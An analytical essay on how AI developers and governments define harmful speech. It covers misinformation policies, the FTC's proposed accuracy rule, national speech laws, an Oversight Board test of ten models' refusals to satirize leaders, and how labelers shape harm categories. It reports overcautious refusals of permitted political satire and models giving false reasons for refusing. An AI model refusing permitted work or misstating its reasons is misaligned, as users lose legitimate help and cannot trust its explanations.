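Company policies differ on whether intent matters, which affects what happens to a user who sincerely believes his vaccine post. The table compares six policies. The Inflection wording comes from a 2024 article in The Conversation by researchers at The Future of Free Speech.

| Policy | What it forbids | Likely result for a sincere user |
|---|---|---|
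| Technology Innovation Institute, 2024 | Verifiable falsehoods spread to cause harm | Allowed, because each fact is true |
| Meta's Llama 4 license, 2025 | Intentional deception, including disinformation | Allowed |
| Google, December 2024 | Misleading claims about harmful health practices, made "in order to deceive" | Allowed |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Does not list misinformation | No rule clearly applies |
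| Anthropic, September 2025 | False or misleading information on medical and scientific matters | Forbidden if the post is misleading |
| Inflection, 2024 | "Content that may spread misinformation" | Probably forbidden |

Google's and Meta's rules are close to the idea of harm as a wrong because they focus on people who intend to deceive. Liars can easily evade these rules, since a model can seldom tell whether a user believes the claim he wants it to write. Anthropic's rule avoids that problem by ignoring intent, so it can apply to a worried mother as well as to a propagandist. Inflection's phrase "may spread" could cover almost any disputed statement.

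None of these policies specifies who decides what is false or misleading. In practice, the developer decides by choosing training examples, and the model applies what it learned to claims that nobody at the company has reviewed. Researchers writing in The Conversation argue that chatbots need less restrictive rules than social media because users mostly see falsehoods only when they ask for them. This is a good argument about the vaccine post, which the user requested and could write himself, but it is weaker when someone asks an honest question and receives a false answer. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues included false statements from chatbots among the cases they studied.

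### Whether AI makes the problem worse

People who consider misinformation a serious harm can point to falsehoods that contributed to visible damage. After a 17-year-old killed three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, false claims that he was an asylum seeker spread online, and riots followed. AI makes such material cheaper to produce. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that the falsehoods in their sample had tens of millions of views in the UK between January 2025 and March 2026. Politics was the most common theme, in 71 of the 112 cases, and the usual format was a video of a prominent person announcing a policy that did not exist.

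But they judged that only 46 of the 112 (41.1%) had substantial potential to contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, financial loss, illness or serious abuse. The other 66 had little or none. Of these, 19 were about subjects that did not matter, and 24 were claims that too few people believed. Most of the rest were only narrowly inaccurate, and in a few cases the people who believed the claim lacked the ability or motivation to act on it.

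These are the researchers' judgments of risk, not measurements of what the claims caused. Fact-checkers also pick claims that seem worth checking, so harmless falsehoods probably make up a larger share of all the falsehoods people see. The fact-checkers were certain of AI's involvement in only 33 cases and nearly certain in 13 more, so people may have made some of the "AI-generated" falsehoods with ordinary editing software.

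Experiments give better evidence of effects, at least in conversation. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version without the usual safeguards raised people's belief when instructed to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered their belief when instructed to argue against it. The standard version had similar effects. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and a later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief.

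In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion in ordinary politics with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 models, and checked about 467,000 of the models' factual claims. Training methods and instructions that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. A developer who trained a model only to win arguments could therefore unintentionally produce one that misinforms people.

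Those who think the problem is overstated point to limited demand for misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that people could already find more falsehoods than they wanted, so making more of them cheaply would change little. Most people get their news from familiar sources, and those who look for conspiracy theories had plenty before chatbots existed. Flagged vaccine stories received few views, which supports this argument.

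The argument is convincing about fake articles and videos, which have to compete for attention, but less so about a chatbot that people already trust and consult, because its answers face no such competition. But in the conspiracy experiment, the researchers told the model which side to argue, and participants agreed to have the conversation. Neither experiment shows how often chatbots mislead people who come with their own questions.

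Warnings about misinformation can also do damage. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite research that people who felt misinformed became less willing to follow COVID-19 guidelines, even though the guidelines were accurate. Someone who hears every day that AI has filled the internet with lies may stop believing true reports too.

There is good evidence for narrow rules on fraud, impersonation and dangerous medical claims. The evidence also supports training a model to answer factual questions accurately. The case for refusing to help users with a disputed or one-sided argument is much weaker, since most falsehoods seem to have little effect and some of the most influential stories are true.

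### Distortion in European and American policy

European and American officials have recently taken up the problem of distorted AI answers, but they do not mean the same thing by distortion.

In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online services. The law's strictest duties apply to designated services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI now has to assess the systemic risks of ChatGPT, including negative effects on elections, civic debate and public health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Disinformation is one way a service can create those risks. OpenAI judges these risks first, and independent auditors and the Commission then review its judgment. The law does not ban false statements or appoint an official to identify them.

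The company also has to consider negative effects on freedom of expression, so it can't satisfy the law simply by refusing everything doubtful. That leaves it with a lot of discretion. OpenAI could cite public health if it decided that vaccine posts were a serious risk and trained its model to refuse them, or free expression if it let the model write them.

American policy concentrates on what a developer hides from its users. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order barred federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". It applies only to what the government buys. A second order, in December 2025, told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when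 the consumer protection law it enforces overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

The FTC responded on July 1, 2026 with a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy". The administration that wanted references to misinformation removed from a federal risk framework now had its own theory of misleading content. The FTC argues that AI companies have told consumers in their advertising, directly or by implication, that their products try to give accurate answers, so consumers expect this. In a passage that the think tank TechFreedom (2026) quotes, the FTC says that truth and accuracy are often "implicit objectives in requests to AI systems". The FTC thinks a company may be deceiving its customers if it secretly trains its model to pursue some other aim, such as an ideological one.

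Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that the FTC's proposed policy covers deliberate steering but excludes "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of technical limits. The motive for steering does not matter. *The Hidden Agenda*, a largely sympathetic newsletter article by aicentral, lists four that the FTC mentions: the company's own convictions, state laws against discrimination, public pressure and employees' politics. A company can avoid the charge by telling users what it is doing, but a sentence in the terms of service will not be enough. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) reports that the notice must "clearly and conspicuously dispel" the idea that the system gives the best answer it can.

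Suppose a mother asks a chatbot whether a vaccine is safe for her daughter, and the developer has trained the model not to mention rare deaths because they might frighten her. This is a good example of deception under the FTC's theory, even if the omission makes her more likely to choose the vaccine and the vaccine protects the child. Under the European law, the company might defend the same answer as protecting public health, though it would also have to account for the mother's right to information. An answer that gives the number of children who have died and compares that risk with the danger of the disease should satisfy both governments.

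The user who wants the alarming vaccine post is harder to satisfy. The FTC would have little reason to complain if the model openly refused, because it would be hiding nothing from him. Quietly making the post less alarming would be more of a problem, because he would believe he had received what he asked for.

### Critics and defenders of the FTC's proposal

The FTC's commissioners voted 2-0 to seek comments on the proposal, and the agency received more than 300, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. Most were critical, including several from conservative and libertarian groups. After comments closed on July 31, PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reported that the agency had not said when it might issue a final statement. None had appeared by early September.

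America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, asked the FTC to adopt the proposal in full. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have built liberal values into their models while presenting them as neutral. The group says a reasonable consumer would not expect this from a product described as useful and reliable. Some evidence fits the complaint. When the researchers in The Conversation tested six chatbots in 2024, all six refused to write posts against letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments, while most wrote posts in favor. The test is old for this field, and users could see the refusals. But it shows that a company's rules can favor one side of a political dispute, whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

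Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports that the FTC also says that more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI answers without checking them. The figure shows that people rely on chatbots, but not what they rely on them for, and someone who asks for a soup recipe has no need to check the answer for ideological neutrality.

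Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, make the fullest objection in their joint *Comments* (2026). They argue that a language model has no original, undistorted state for a developer to restore. Developers make a model useful by training it on human preferences, which contain values. You can check whether a single fact in an answer is accurate, but in their view it makes no sense to call a model's behavior as a whole accurate.

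They also ask the reader to imagine an agency applying the same policy to newspapers. The agency announces that newspapers claim to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Nobody would call that consumer protection, they say. A later FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety. Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it would be regulating misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect, rather than editorial judgment.

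The FTC's choice of examples makes that reply less persuasive. Its proposal warns of developers who want to correct "historical injustices" or promote "so-called 'equity'", and the joint comment points out that the 2025 order objected to ideas including critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism. CyberScoop counted more than half a dozen footnotes in the proposal that mention Anthropic. The proposal does not mention Elon Musk, who has said publicly that he intervened when Grok's answers upset him. If the wrong is undisclosed steering, the proposal should at least mention his interventions, though he made some of them in public.

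Three writers at the libertarian Cato Institute also object that the FTC wants to judge a model's accuracy the way it judges the medical claims of dietary supplements, which they call an "absurd comparison". Many questions that people ask a chatbot have no single correct answer, unlike the question of whether a supplement lowers blood pressure. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Michael Lawler, a Republican, want to ensure that companies may still prevent their models from discriminating. The FTC's main target is Colorado's AI law, which can make developers liable for discriminatory outcomes. The FTC (2026) says the law appears to push companies into altering outputs for ideological reasons. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, replies that the original law required protection against algorithmic discrimination and did not expressly require any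 bias, and that the FTC barely argues that federal law overrides it.

The defenders are right about one narrow case. A company that sells factual answers and secretly trains its model to give false ones has cheated its customers, whatever its politics. But this is hard to prove. PYMNTS notes that models already give different answers to the same question and that the FTC has no test to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one. If officials had only the answers, they would have to judge what is true in order to decide which answers were distorted. They would have less need to do this if they also had the company's training instructions. If a company advertised complete answers about vaccines, a document telling its trainers to leave out deaths would be stronger evidence of deception than a large number of answers that an official considered slanted.

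## Cultural sensitivity and national speech laws

People who disagree about accuracy can at least appeal to facts. Whether a text is insulting depends partly on where people read it, so researchers and officials often ask AI companies for "cultural sensitivity". The phrase covers both knowing what insults people in a place and deferring to those in power there.

In Chinese, "to give a clock" sounds like a phrase for attending a dying relative, so a clock is a poor birthday present for a Chinese grandmother. A chatbot that explains this can help a user avoid an unintended insult, or help a novelist write a character who makes that mistake. A chatbot that refuses to write a limerick about Thailand's king takes a choice away from the user instead of informing it. The refusal may look culturally sensitive because many Thais revere the king, but Thai law also punishes insulting him with three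 to fifteen years in prison.

Cultural sensitivity and compliance with speech laws are hard to separate in practice, because many Thais would dislike the limerick even if it were legal. Nobody can reliably measure how many, since those who would enjoy it have good reason to keep quiet.

### The case for local definitions

Some harms are easy to miss without local knowledge. Suppose a user wants a message telling a coworker that he belongs in a sewer. That is a crude insult in Chicago, but in India, where people at the bottom of the caste order have long had to clean sewers by hand, it may be an attack on the man's caste. A model trained mostly on American examples could treat it as ordinary rudeness.

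The Aya red-teaming dataset (Aakanksha et al., 2024) contains prompts meant to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses, each labeled as global or local. A harm is global if people in nearly any culture would recognize it, and local if recognizing it takes knowledge of a particular culture or history. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) counts about 900 of these prompts in French, all written by native speakers.

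A local harm can still belong to a core category. In farming regions where many suicides involve pesticides, a question about pesticides may be a warning sign that someone in California would overlook. People in both places would agree that the death would be terrible, and local knowledge only helps them recognize the risk.

Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, argue that existing lists of harms are too general to use as they stand. They borrow an idea from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how communities take up human rights. They distinguish translation, in which specialists bring a finished list to people in a new setting, from vernacularization, in which the people there adopt the principle and work out for themselves what it requires.

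A school is one example of a local setting. American students have narrower speech rights in class than in public, and teachers are allowed to watch them more closely than the police are allowed to watch adults. Students also need room to make mistakes without lasting embarrassment. A chatbot that ridicules a wrong answer in front of a class could therefore do more damage than one that teases an adult at home.

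As with human rights, vernacularization means adapting a shared principle to a community, so a ministry could not use it to justify a local definition that abandons the principle. But somebody has to speak for the community. Students and their principal, for example, may disagree about when a joke about a teacher becomes harassment, and the principal is more likely to be on the committee that decides.

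The strongest practical argument for local work is the poor state of safety data outside English. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, chosen to represent languages with little, moderate and plentiful data. They found that a collection advertised as covering many languages may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts for one of them. One 2026 project used the same translation process for Hausa and Swahili. Its Swahili policy texts scored about 93 for quality, but its Hausa texts scored about 66, below the project's own threshold.

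These gaps affect core harms. In one study, a 2023 model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of harmful requests in Swahili. Developers have since largely fixed this problem for single requests, but in a 2026 test, longer conversations in languages with little data still produced harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. In another test, with only 14 prompts per language, refusal rates were about 90% in English and 40% in Hausa.

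The audit also found no self-harm or sexual-content data by native speakers in Hausa or Swahili, although native speakers had produced data on hate and offensive speech in both. These contested categories are therefore better covered than suicide, which nearly everyone agrees is a harm, probably because almost all the native-speaker data comes from Twitter, where insults are easy to collect. A Hausa speaker who tells a chatbot that she wants to die needs a good answer regardless of local views on blasphemy. Developers need Hausa speakers to help provide that answer, but can do so without a separate Hausa definition of harm.

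### Whose culture the local text represents

A developer who looks for a culture's view of what is offensive may find its government's view instead. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, gives the example of Russia, which in 2023 expanded its restrictions on what it calls LGBT propaganda. Because publicly dissenting from the state's position is now effectively a crime, Russian web pages on the subject mostly repeat that position. The model's developers concluded that the text reflected legal suppression rather than social consensus, and filtered it. Their argument is good, but they also had to decide for themselves which Russian opinions were authentic.

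Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched two large collections of web text that developers use for training for state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. That definition includes editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC, so they also recorded how much control each government has over the media. State media supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 7.8% in Belarusian and 6.8% in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia.

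About 85% of the Khmer state media pages came from outlets classed as state-controlled. Some of these pages may not be Cambodian propaganda, because since 2025 the same classification has counted the American broadcasters Voice of America and Radio Free Asia as state-controlled. Both have long published in Khmer, so a model may be learning about Cambodia from more than one government.

State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but the share of those pages that came from government-controlled outlets had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93%. The last jump occurred largely because independent outlets, for their own reasons, began to block the programs that collect web pages. Li and colleagues also had models look up articles before answering questions about disputed territories. When the articles came from one country's state media, the answers moved toward that country's claims, most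 strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

Experimental evidence also indicates that such text changes a model's politics. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an open model further training on media coordinated by the Chinese state, and it then answered questions about China's institutions and leaders more favorably. In tests from 2023 and 2024, commercial models also answered such questions more favorably in Chinese than in English. Those tests do not show that state media caused the difference, since Chinese and English text differ in many other ways, but the training experiment shows that it could have.

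A single worldwide list of harmful speech can still be culturally biased, because most of the people who draft such lists work in the United States or Europe and notice the insults they grew up with. But a general list can include harms that are better known elsewhere. OpenAI's moderation guide, for instance, includes caste among its protected traits. An Indian user benefits even if he lives in New Jersey, and adding caste gave no government the power to rewrite the rest of the list.

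### How governments write their own definitions

The Future of Free Speech's 2025 report *That Violates My Policies* examined AI laws and policies in six jurisdictions, including China and India, and the practices of eight AI companies. The examples below show that a government can influence a chatbot through detailed standards, a court order or a public complaint.

China has the most detailed rules. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services open to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". The official list of twelve values includes democracy and freedom as well as patriotism and harmony, so a developer cannot tell from the list alone what a model may write. A single article of the measures forbids content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image, along with ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. Few people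 outside the government would call all of these harms, but developers have to exclude them all.

The February 2024 guidance that lists 31 risks turns these duties into tests. A developer must write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The developer must also write at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The model therefore has to talk about China in a way that officials accept, because a company cannot comply by making it refuse every question about politics.

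In July 2025, the same week it praised Hitler, Grok posted vulgar insults in Turkish. An Ankara court blocked access to about 50 posts after prosecutors said they insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. ASY Legal's *Regulating AI Speech In Turkey* (2025) explains that Turkish authorities can judge a chatbot's output under existing rules on speech and public order, so they did not need a new AI law.

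A single court order in Turkey covered both an obscene remark about the president's dead mother and insults to the president himself. Few people would defend the remark about his mother as political criticism. A president has a much weaker claim to freedom from ridicule, yet insulting him carries up to four years in prison in Turkey. Combining the two in one order makes it difficult to support the part about his mother without also supporting the part about him.

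The same law applies to journalists. Global Freedom of Expression (2025), a newsletter from Columbia University, reported that at least 27 members of the media were in jail in Turkey that November, and that others were on trial for offenses including insulting the president. By the end of 2024, Turkey had blocked more than 1.26 million websites and domain names. *Digital Lockdown* (2026), by the Turkish free expression group İFÖD, describes how the authorities also slowed internet connections and hid social media accounts from users in Turkey during 2025. A company that used Turkish law to judge what offends people in Turkey would be relying on a government that has silenced many of the people who disagree with it.

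In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of policies that some experts described as fascist. People complained, fairly, of unequal treatment because Gemini had been more guarded about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. But Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's junior minister for information technology, objected to the answer itself, saying that it broke the country's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal law.

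Google said that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics and that it had worked quickly to address the problem. Within days the ministry told companies to get permission before offering unreliable or under-tested models in India, but it dropped the demand two weeks later. In March, Google also limited what Gemini would say about elections. It had announced such limits in December, before the dispute, so they were not clearly a concession.

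### Ten models and a limerick about a king

A national speech law does the most damage to free speech abroad if AI models apply it to people who live outside the country. The best evidence on this is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which tested ten models, including one of Meta's. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about posts, and Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

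In March 2026 its researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They chose five jurisdictions that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The four targets in each jurisdiction were a named leader, a high office, an institution such as the ruling party, and the government as a whole.

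The researchers made seven requests about each target, five times per model, and collected 13,524 responses. One request was for a limerick satirizing the target and another for a protest flyer criticizing it. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify violence or joke about it. The researchers sent every request in English from an Australian internet address, mostly to computers in the United States. They also turned off the cloud providers' extra filters to test the models themselves.

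A limerick that praised the king, or didn't criticize him, counted as a refusal. This makes sense because a user who asks for satire and gets a compliment hasn't received what they asked for. The classifiers that sorted the responses agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a sample.

For flyers and limericks together, the models refused an average of 34% of requests about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of requests about the permissive ones, but the rates varied widely between models. The table shows the eight models for which the Board gives both rates in its discussion.

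| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Two of Google's models behaved quite differently from each other, so a company's general attitude to foreign governments can't fully explain how its models behave. DeepSeek has to follow Chinese law at home, but its models didn't refuse much more often than Meta's or Google's. They stood out when the Board asked for opinions. DeepSeek-V3 gave an answer favorable to China's authorities all 60 times, while DeepSeek-R1 gave an answer favorable to Turkey's authorities only 2% of the time.

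Kings appear in both groups, so the models were probably not simply avoiding royalty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Charles III of the United Kingdom and none of the five against Vajiralongkorn of Thailand. Llama 4 Maverick did the same and also refused all five against Sihamoni of Cambodia. Gemini 3 Pro wrote five against Charles, one against Vajiralongkorn and none against Sihamoni.

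These counts are for flyers. The models refused limericks less often, and there is good reason to treat the two differently. In its flyer request, the Board said there was a protest in the country concerned. Someone who hands out flyers against the king at a protest in Thailand may go to prison, so a refusal could reflect the risk to the protester rather than deference to the king. The Board worries about demonstrators in Brisbane who want to criticize China or Saudi Arabia, but its request placed the protest in those countries. The limerick request mentioned no protest, so it is a cleaner test of whether a model will mock one king but not another.

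### Reasons that models gave

Some refusals cited the law. Gemini 3 Pro told the user that it could not generate content that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws", which prohibit insulting a monarch. The user was in Australia, where no such law applied. Other refusals cited a general policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Erdoğan, saying that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country", although it wrote every flyer the researchers requested against Donald Trump.

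Llama 4 Maverick refused to write a flyer against King Sihamoni of Cambodia because criticizing individuals in a sensitive political context can be "risky and potentially harmful". This is the language of a company's harm rule, but the user could not tell from the refusal whether the danger was to himself, to Cambodians or to the king's reputation.

The Board warns that a model's explanation for refusing a request is unreliable. Claude's supposed rule about all political figures, for example, cannot have been the rule it was following. But users read these explanations as company policy and may conclude that criticizing any leader is forbidden.

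The models refused 41% of requests for opinions and more than 90% of requests involving violence, for both permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. When they answered requests for opinions, their answers were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to state that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Advice against protesting often did not amount to approval of the restrictive governments. Of the 232 responses that gave this advice for restrictive jurisdictions, 133 mentioned risk, a reason that someone who opposed the law could also give.

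### What could have caused the difference

The Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for jurisdictions with restrictive speech laws, after allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets. But the plausible range runs from 2.75 to 27, and ten jurisdictions are too few to separate the effect of a speech law from other differences between countries such as Saudi Arabia and Chile.

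In some cases, such as Turkey and Taiwan, speech laws do not predict whether a model will refuse to criticize a leader. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdoğan, whose government prosecutes people for insulting him. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of the five flyers against Lai Ching-te, the president of Taiwan, where such criticism is legal. Its refusal rate was 47.5% for Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. Perhaps the model had learned to treat anything about China and Taiwan as sensitive, whoever the target was.

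The Board lists three possible causes: associations in the training data, side effects of later training, and deliberate restrictions. The data may include government propaganda, but a model could also learn to avoid jokes about the Thai king from newspaper articles that condemn the laws against them, because those articles repeatedly connect the jokes with prison. The developer would then have reproduced the effect of a law that neither it nor the journalists support. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, the Board member who helped lead the research, suggests that companies may have failed to check their models rather than set out to censor anyone. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that several AI companies did not immediately reply when asked about the findings.

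The test also leaves out the people these laws affect most. The researchers used only English and one Australian address, so they could not see whether a Thai user writing in Thai from Bangkok gets more refusals. They also tested the underlying models rather than the public chatbots, to which companies may add further rules.

For the user in Brisbane, the limerick is as easy a case as the religious joke that a man reads alone. No law forbids it there, and Feinberg's "nature of the locality" also favors the user. OpenAI's rule about local law gives no reason to apply Thai law in Australia. A refusal could be justified only by the offense Thais might feel at knowing such limericks exist.

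A user in Bangkok is in real danger if he shares the limerick about the king. Foreigners are too. FIRE's *Free Speech Dispatch* reports that an American academic was charged with lèse-majesté there in 2025, though prosecutors later dropped the charge. But the danger comes from the Thai state, and a competent adult may decide to take that risk. A warning would protect him almost as well as a refusal, and would still let him write about his own king.

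### Mocking what others hold sacred

A company might try to respect every culture equally by forbidding its model to mock what others hold sacred. In 2025 an Indonesian court used a similar principle to sentence Ratu Thalisa, a transgender woman with a large TikTok following, to nearly three years in prison for holding up a picture of Jesus and telling him to get a haircut. She was responding to a viewer who had told her to cut her hair so that she would look like a man.

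Christians are a minority in Indonesia, and some have suffered attacks on their churches. They have more reason than most Christians in Texas to fear that public mockery will encourage attacks. But the court protected them by imprisoning a member of another minority, who had been responding to an insult directed at her.

Also in 2025, Hamit Coskun burned a Quran outside the Turkish consulate in London and said he was protesting against Erdoğan's government. A man attacked him with a knife. The judge who convicted Coskun of a public order offense treated the violence against him as evidence of his guilt. A higher court overturned the conviction that October. Muslims are a minority in Britain, and many understandably saw the burning as an attack on them. In Turkey, the same act would challenge the religion of the majority and a government that prosecutes people for insulting it.

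A rule that models should defer to whatever a society officially holds sacred would also cover the limerick about Thailand's king, because the country's constitution places him in a position of "revered worship". A model following that rule would have to protect him along with Jesus and the Quran.

Under a rule based on Waldron's distinction between attacking people and attacking their beliefs, the model would refuse to call Indonesian Christians vermin but would joke about Jesus's hair and the king of Thailand. That is probably the better rule for a company with users in many countries, because it protects believers without giving their governments or clergy a veto over what the model says. It serves less well an Indonesian Christian who has seen mockery of her religion lead to attacks on her church, and who may not care whether the joke was about Jesus or about her. But it would be hard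 to write a rule that protects her from that joke without also protecting the king from jokes about him.

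## How labelers and classifiers settle what a category means

A rule that lets a model joke about Jesus's hair but not call Christians vermin leaves many jokes in between to be judged. Companies usually pay people to sort examples and then train a model to imitate their decisions. What "hateful" or "harmful" means in practice depends largely on those people's answers and how the company combines them.

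### From a guideline to a refusal

Suppose a company wants a moderation classifier for hate. It writes a guideline for its labelers, who read thousands of texts and mark each one as hateful or not. Several labelers usually judge the same text, so the company has to combine their answers into one label, a step called aggregation. It trains the classifier to predict that label for new texts. Finally, it chooses a threshold and blocks any text that scores above it.

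The labelers' guideline is often much stricter than the public policy. In *CoPE*, a paper about a small model for labeling content, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) explain that platforms write these guidelines as black-and-white codes. Platforms mostly do not let reviewers use discretion, because hundreds or thousands of them have to reach the same decision about the same post. A public policy may forbid "hateful" jokes, while the code specifies whether comparing a religion's followers to sheep is hateful. Outsiders can rarely check the later steps either. *CoPE* notes that developers who publish their categories often keep private the severity data they use to set thresholds.

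Training a chatbot to refuse works somewhat differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labelers compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

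where a and b are the two scores. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer a polite refusal to a joke about a religion. The refusal then scores about 0.4 points higher than the joke. Further training pushes the chatbot toward higher-scoring answers. Developers limit how far this can go, but the method does not aim to preserve the 60–40 split, and the chatbot may end up refusing nearly every time.

### Anthropic's move from crowdworkers to written principles

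In early chatbot research, labelers sometimes had no detailed codebook. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful answer, and in others they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful one. The researchers wanted to test a training method rather than define harm, so they largely let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves.

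Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices between pairs of answers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some pairs must have been nearly equal, so this doesn't mean that the two groups had opposite values. But Anthropic published the comparisons and other developers trained models on them, so the workers' unexplained judgments also influenced those models.

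In December 2022 Anthropic described a different method in *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues. A model criticized its own answers against a short list of written principles, revised the answers, and was trained on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers using a principle drawn at random from the list. Its choices replaced the crowdworkers' choices about harm, while people still judged helpfulness.

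In one instruction, Anthropic asked the model to find anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" in an answer. Anyone can read and object to that instruction, unlike the crowdworkers' private reasons. But it doesn't define "harmful" or "toxic", so the model has to interpret the words using what it learned from its training text and from earlier human feedback. Anthropic had moved the judgment from crowdworkers, who could at least say why they chose an answer, to a model whose explanation may not match what caused its choice.

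Newer moderation classifiers read a written policy along with the text they are judging, so a company can change its definition of hate by editing the policy instead of paying for new labels. Chakrabarti and Willner, whose company makes such a classifier, report that it is at least as accurate as much larger models in seven areas of harm. But they trained it to follow clear policies and built their training data to be unambiguous, so their result is better evidence that a small model can apply a precise rule than that it can apply a vague one, such as a policy that just forbids "demeaning" jokes.

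Research has identified two problems with relying on a model to interpret a category. Small changes in the wording of the instructions can change a model's decisions. Classifiers that are equally accurate overall can also disagree about the same text because of trivial choices in training, such as the random number used to start the process. One classifier may therefore remove a user's joke that another would allow, even though the written policy and the labelers' answers were the same for both.

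### Whose judgments the labels record

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked whether labelers' beliefs predict what they call toxic. In one online study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, and in another, 173 people rated 571. The posts included attacks on Black people, vulgar language, and writing in African American English. Participants also answered questions about their politics and their attitudes to race and free speech.

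More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A classifier trained mostly on their answers would miss more of the attacks and wrongly flag more ordinary speech. The first study compares many people's reactions to the same 15 posts, and the second makes it less likely that those posts were unusual. Neither study can show that changing people's beliefs would change their ratings, or establish whose ratings a company should use.

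Most datasets have only a few labelers per text, which makes it hard to tell a real difference between groups from luck. Suppose 40% of the public would call a chatbot's answer unsafe. If a company picks five people at random, there is a 32% chance that at least three will call it unsafe, giving the answer the minority's label. With 123 people, the chance of a minority label falls to about 1%.

The *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has two parts. In one, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. In the other, 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with about 60 to 70 ratings for each. The dataset includes each person's ratings and background, so researchers can compare how men and women, or Americans and Indians, rated the same conversations. Comparisons between narrower groups are less reliable, because splitting 123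 people by race, sex and age at once leaves only a few in each group. The people talking to the chatbot were trying to provoke it, so the conversations don't represent ordinary use.

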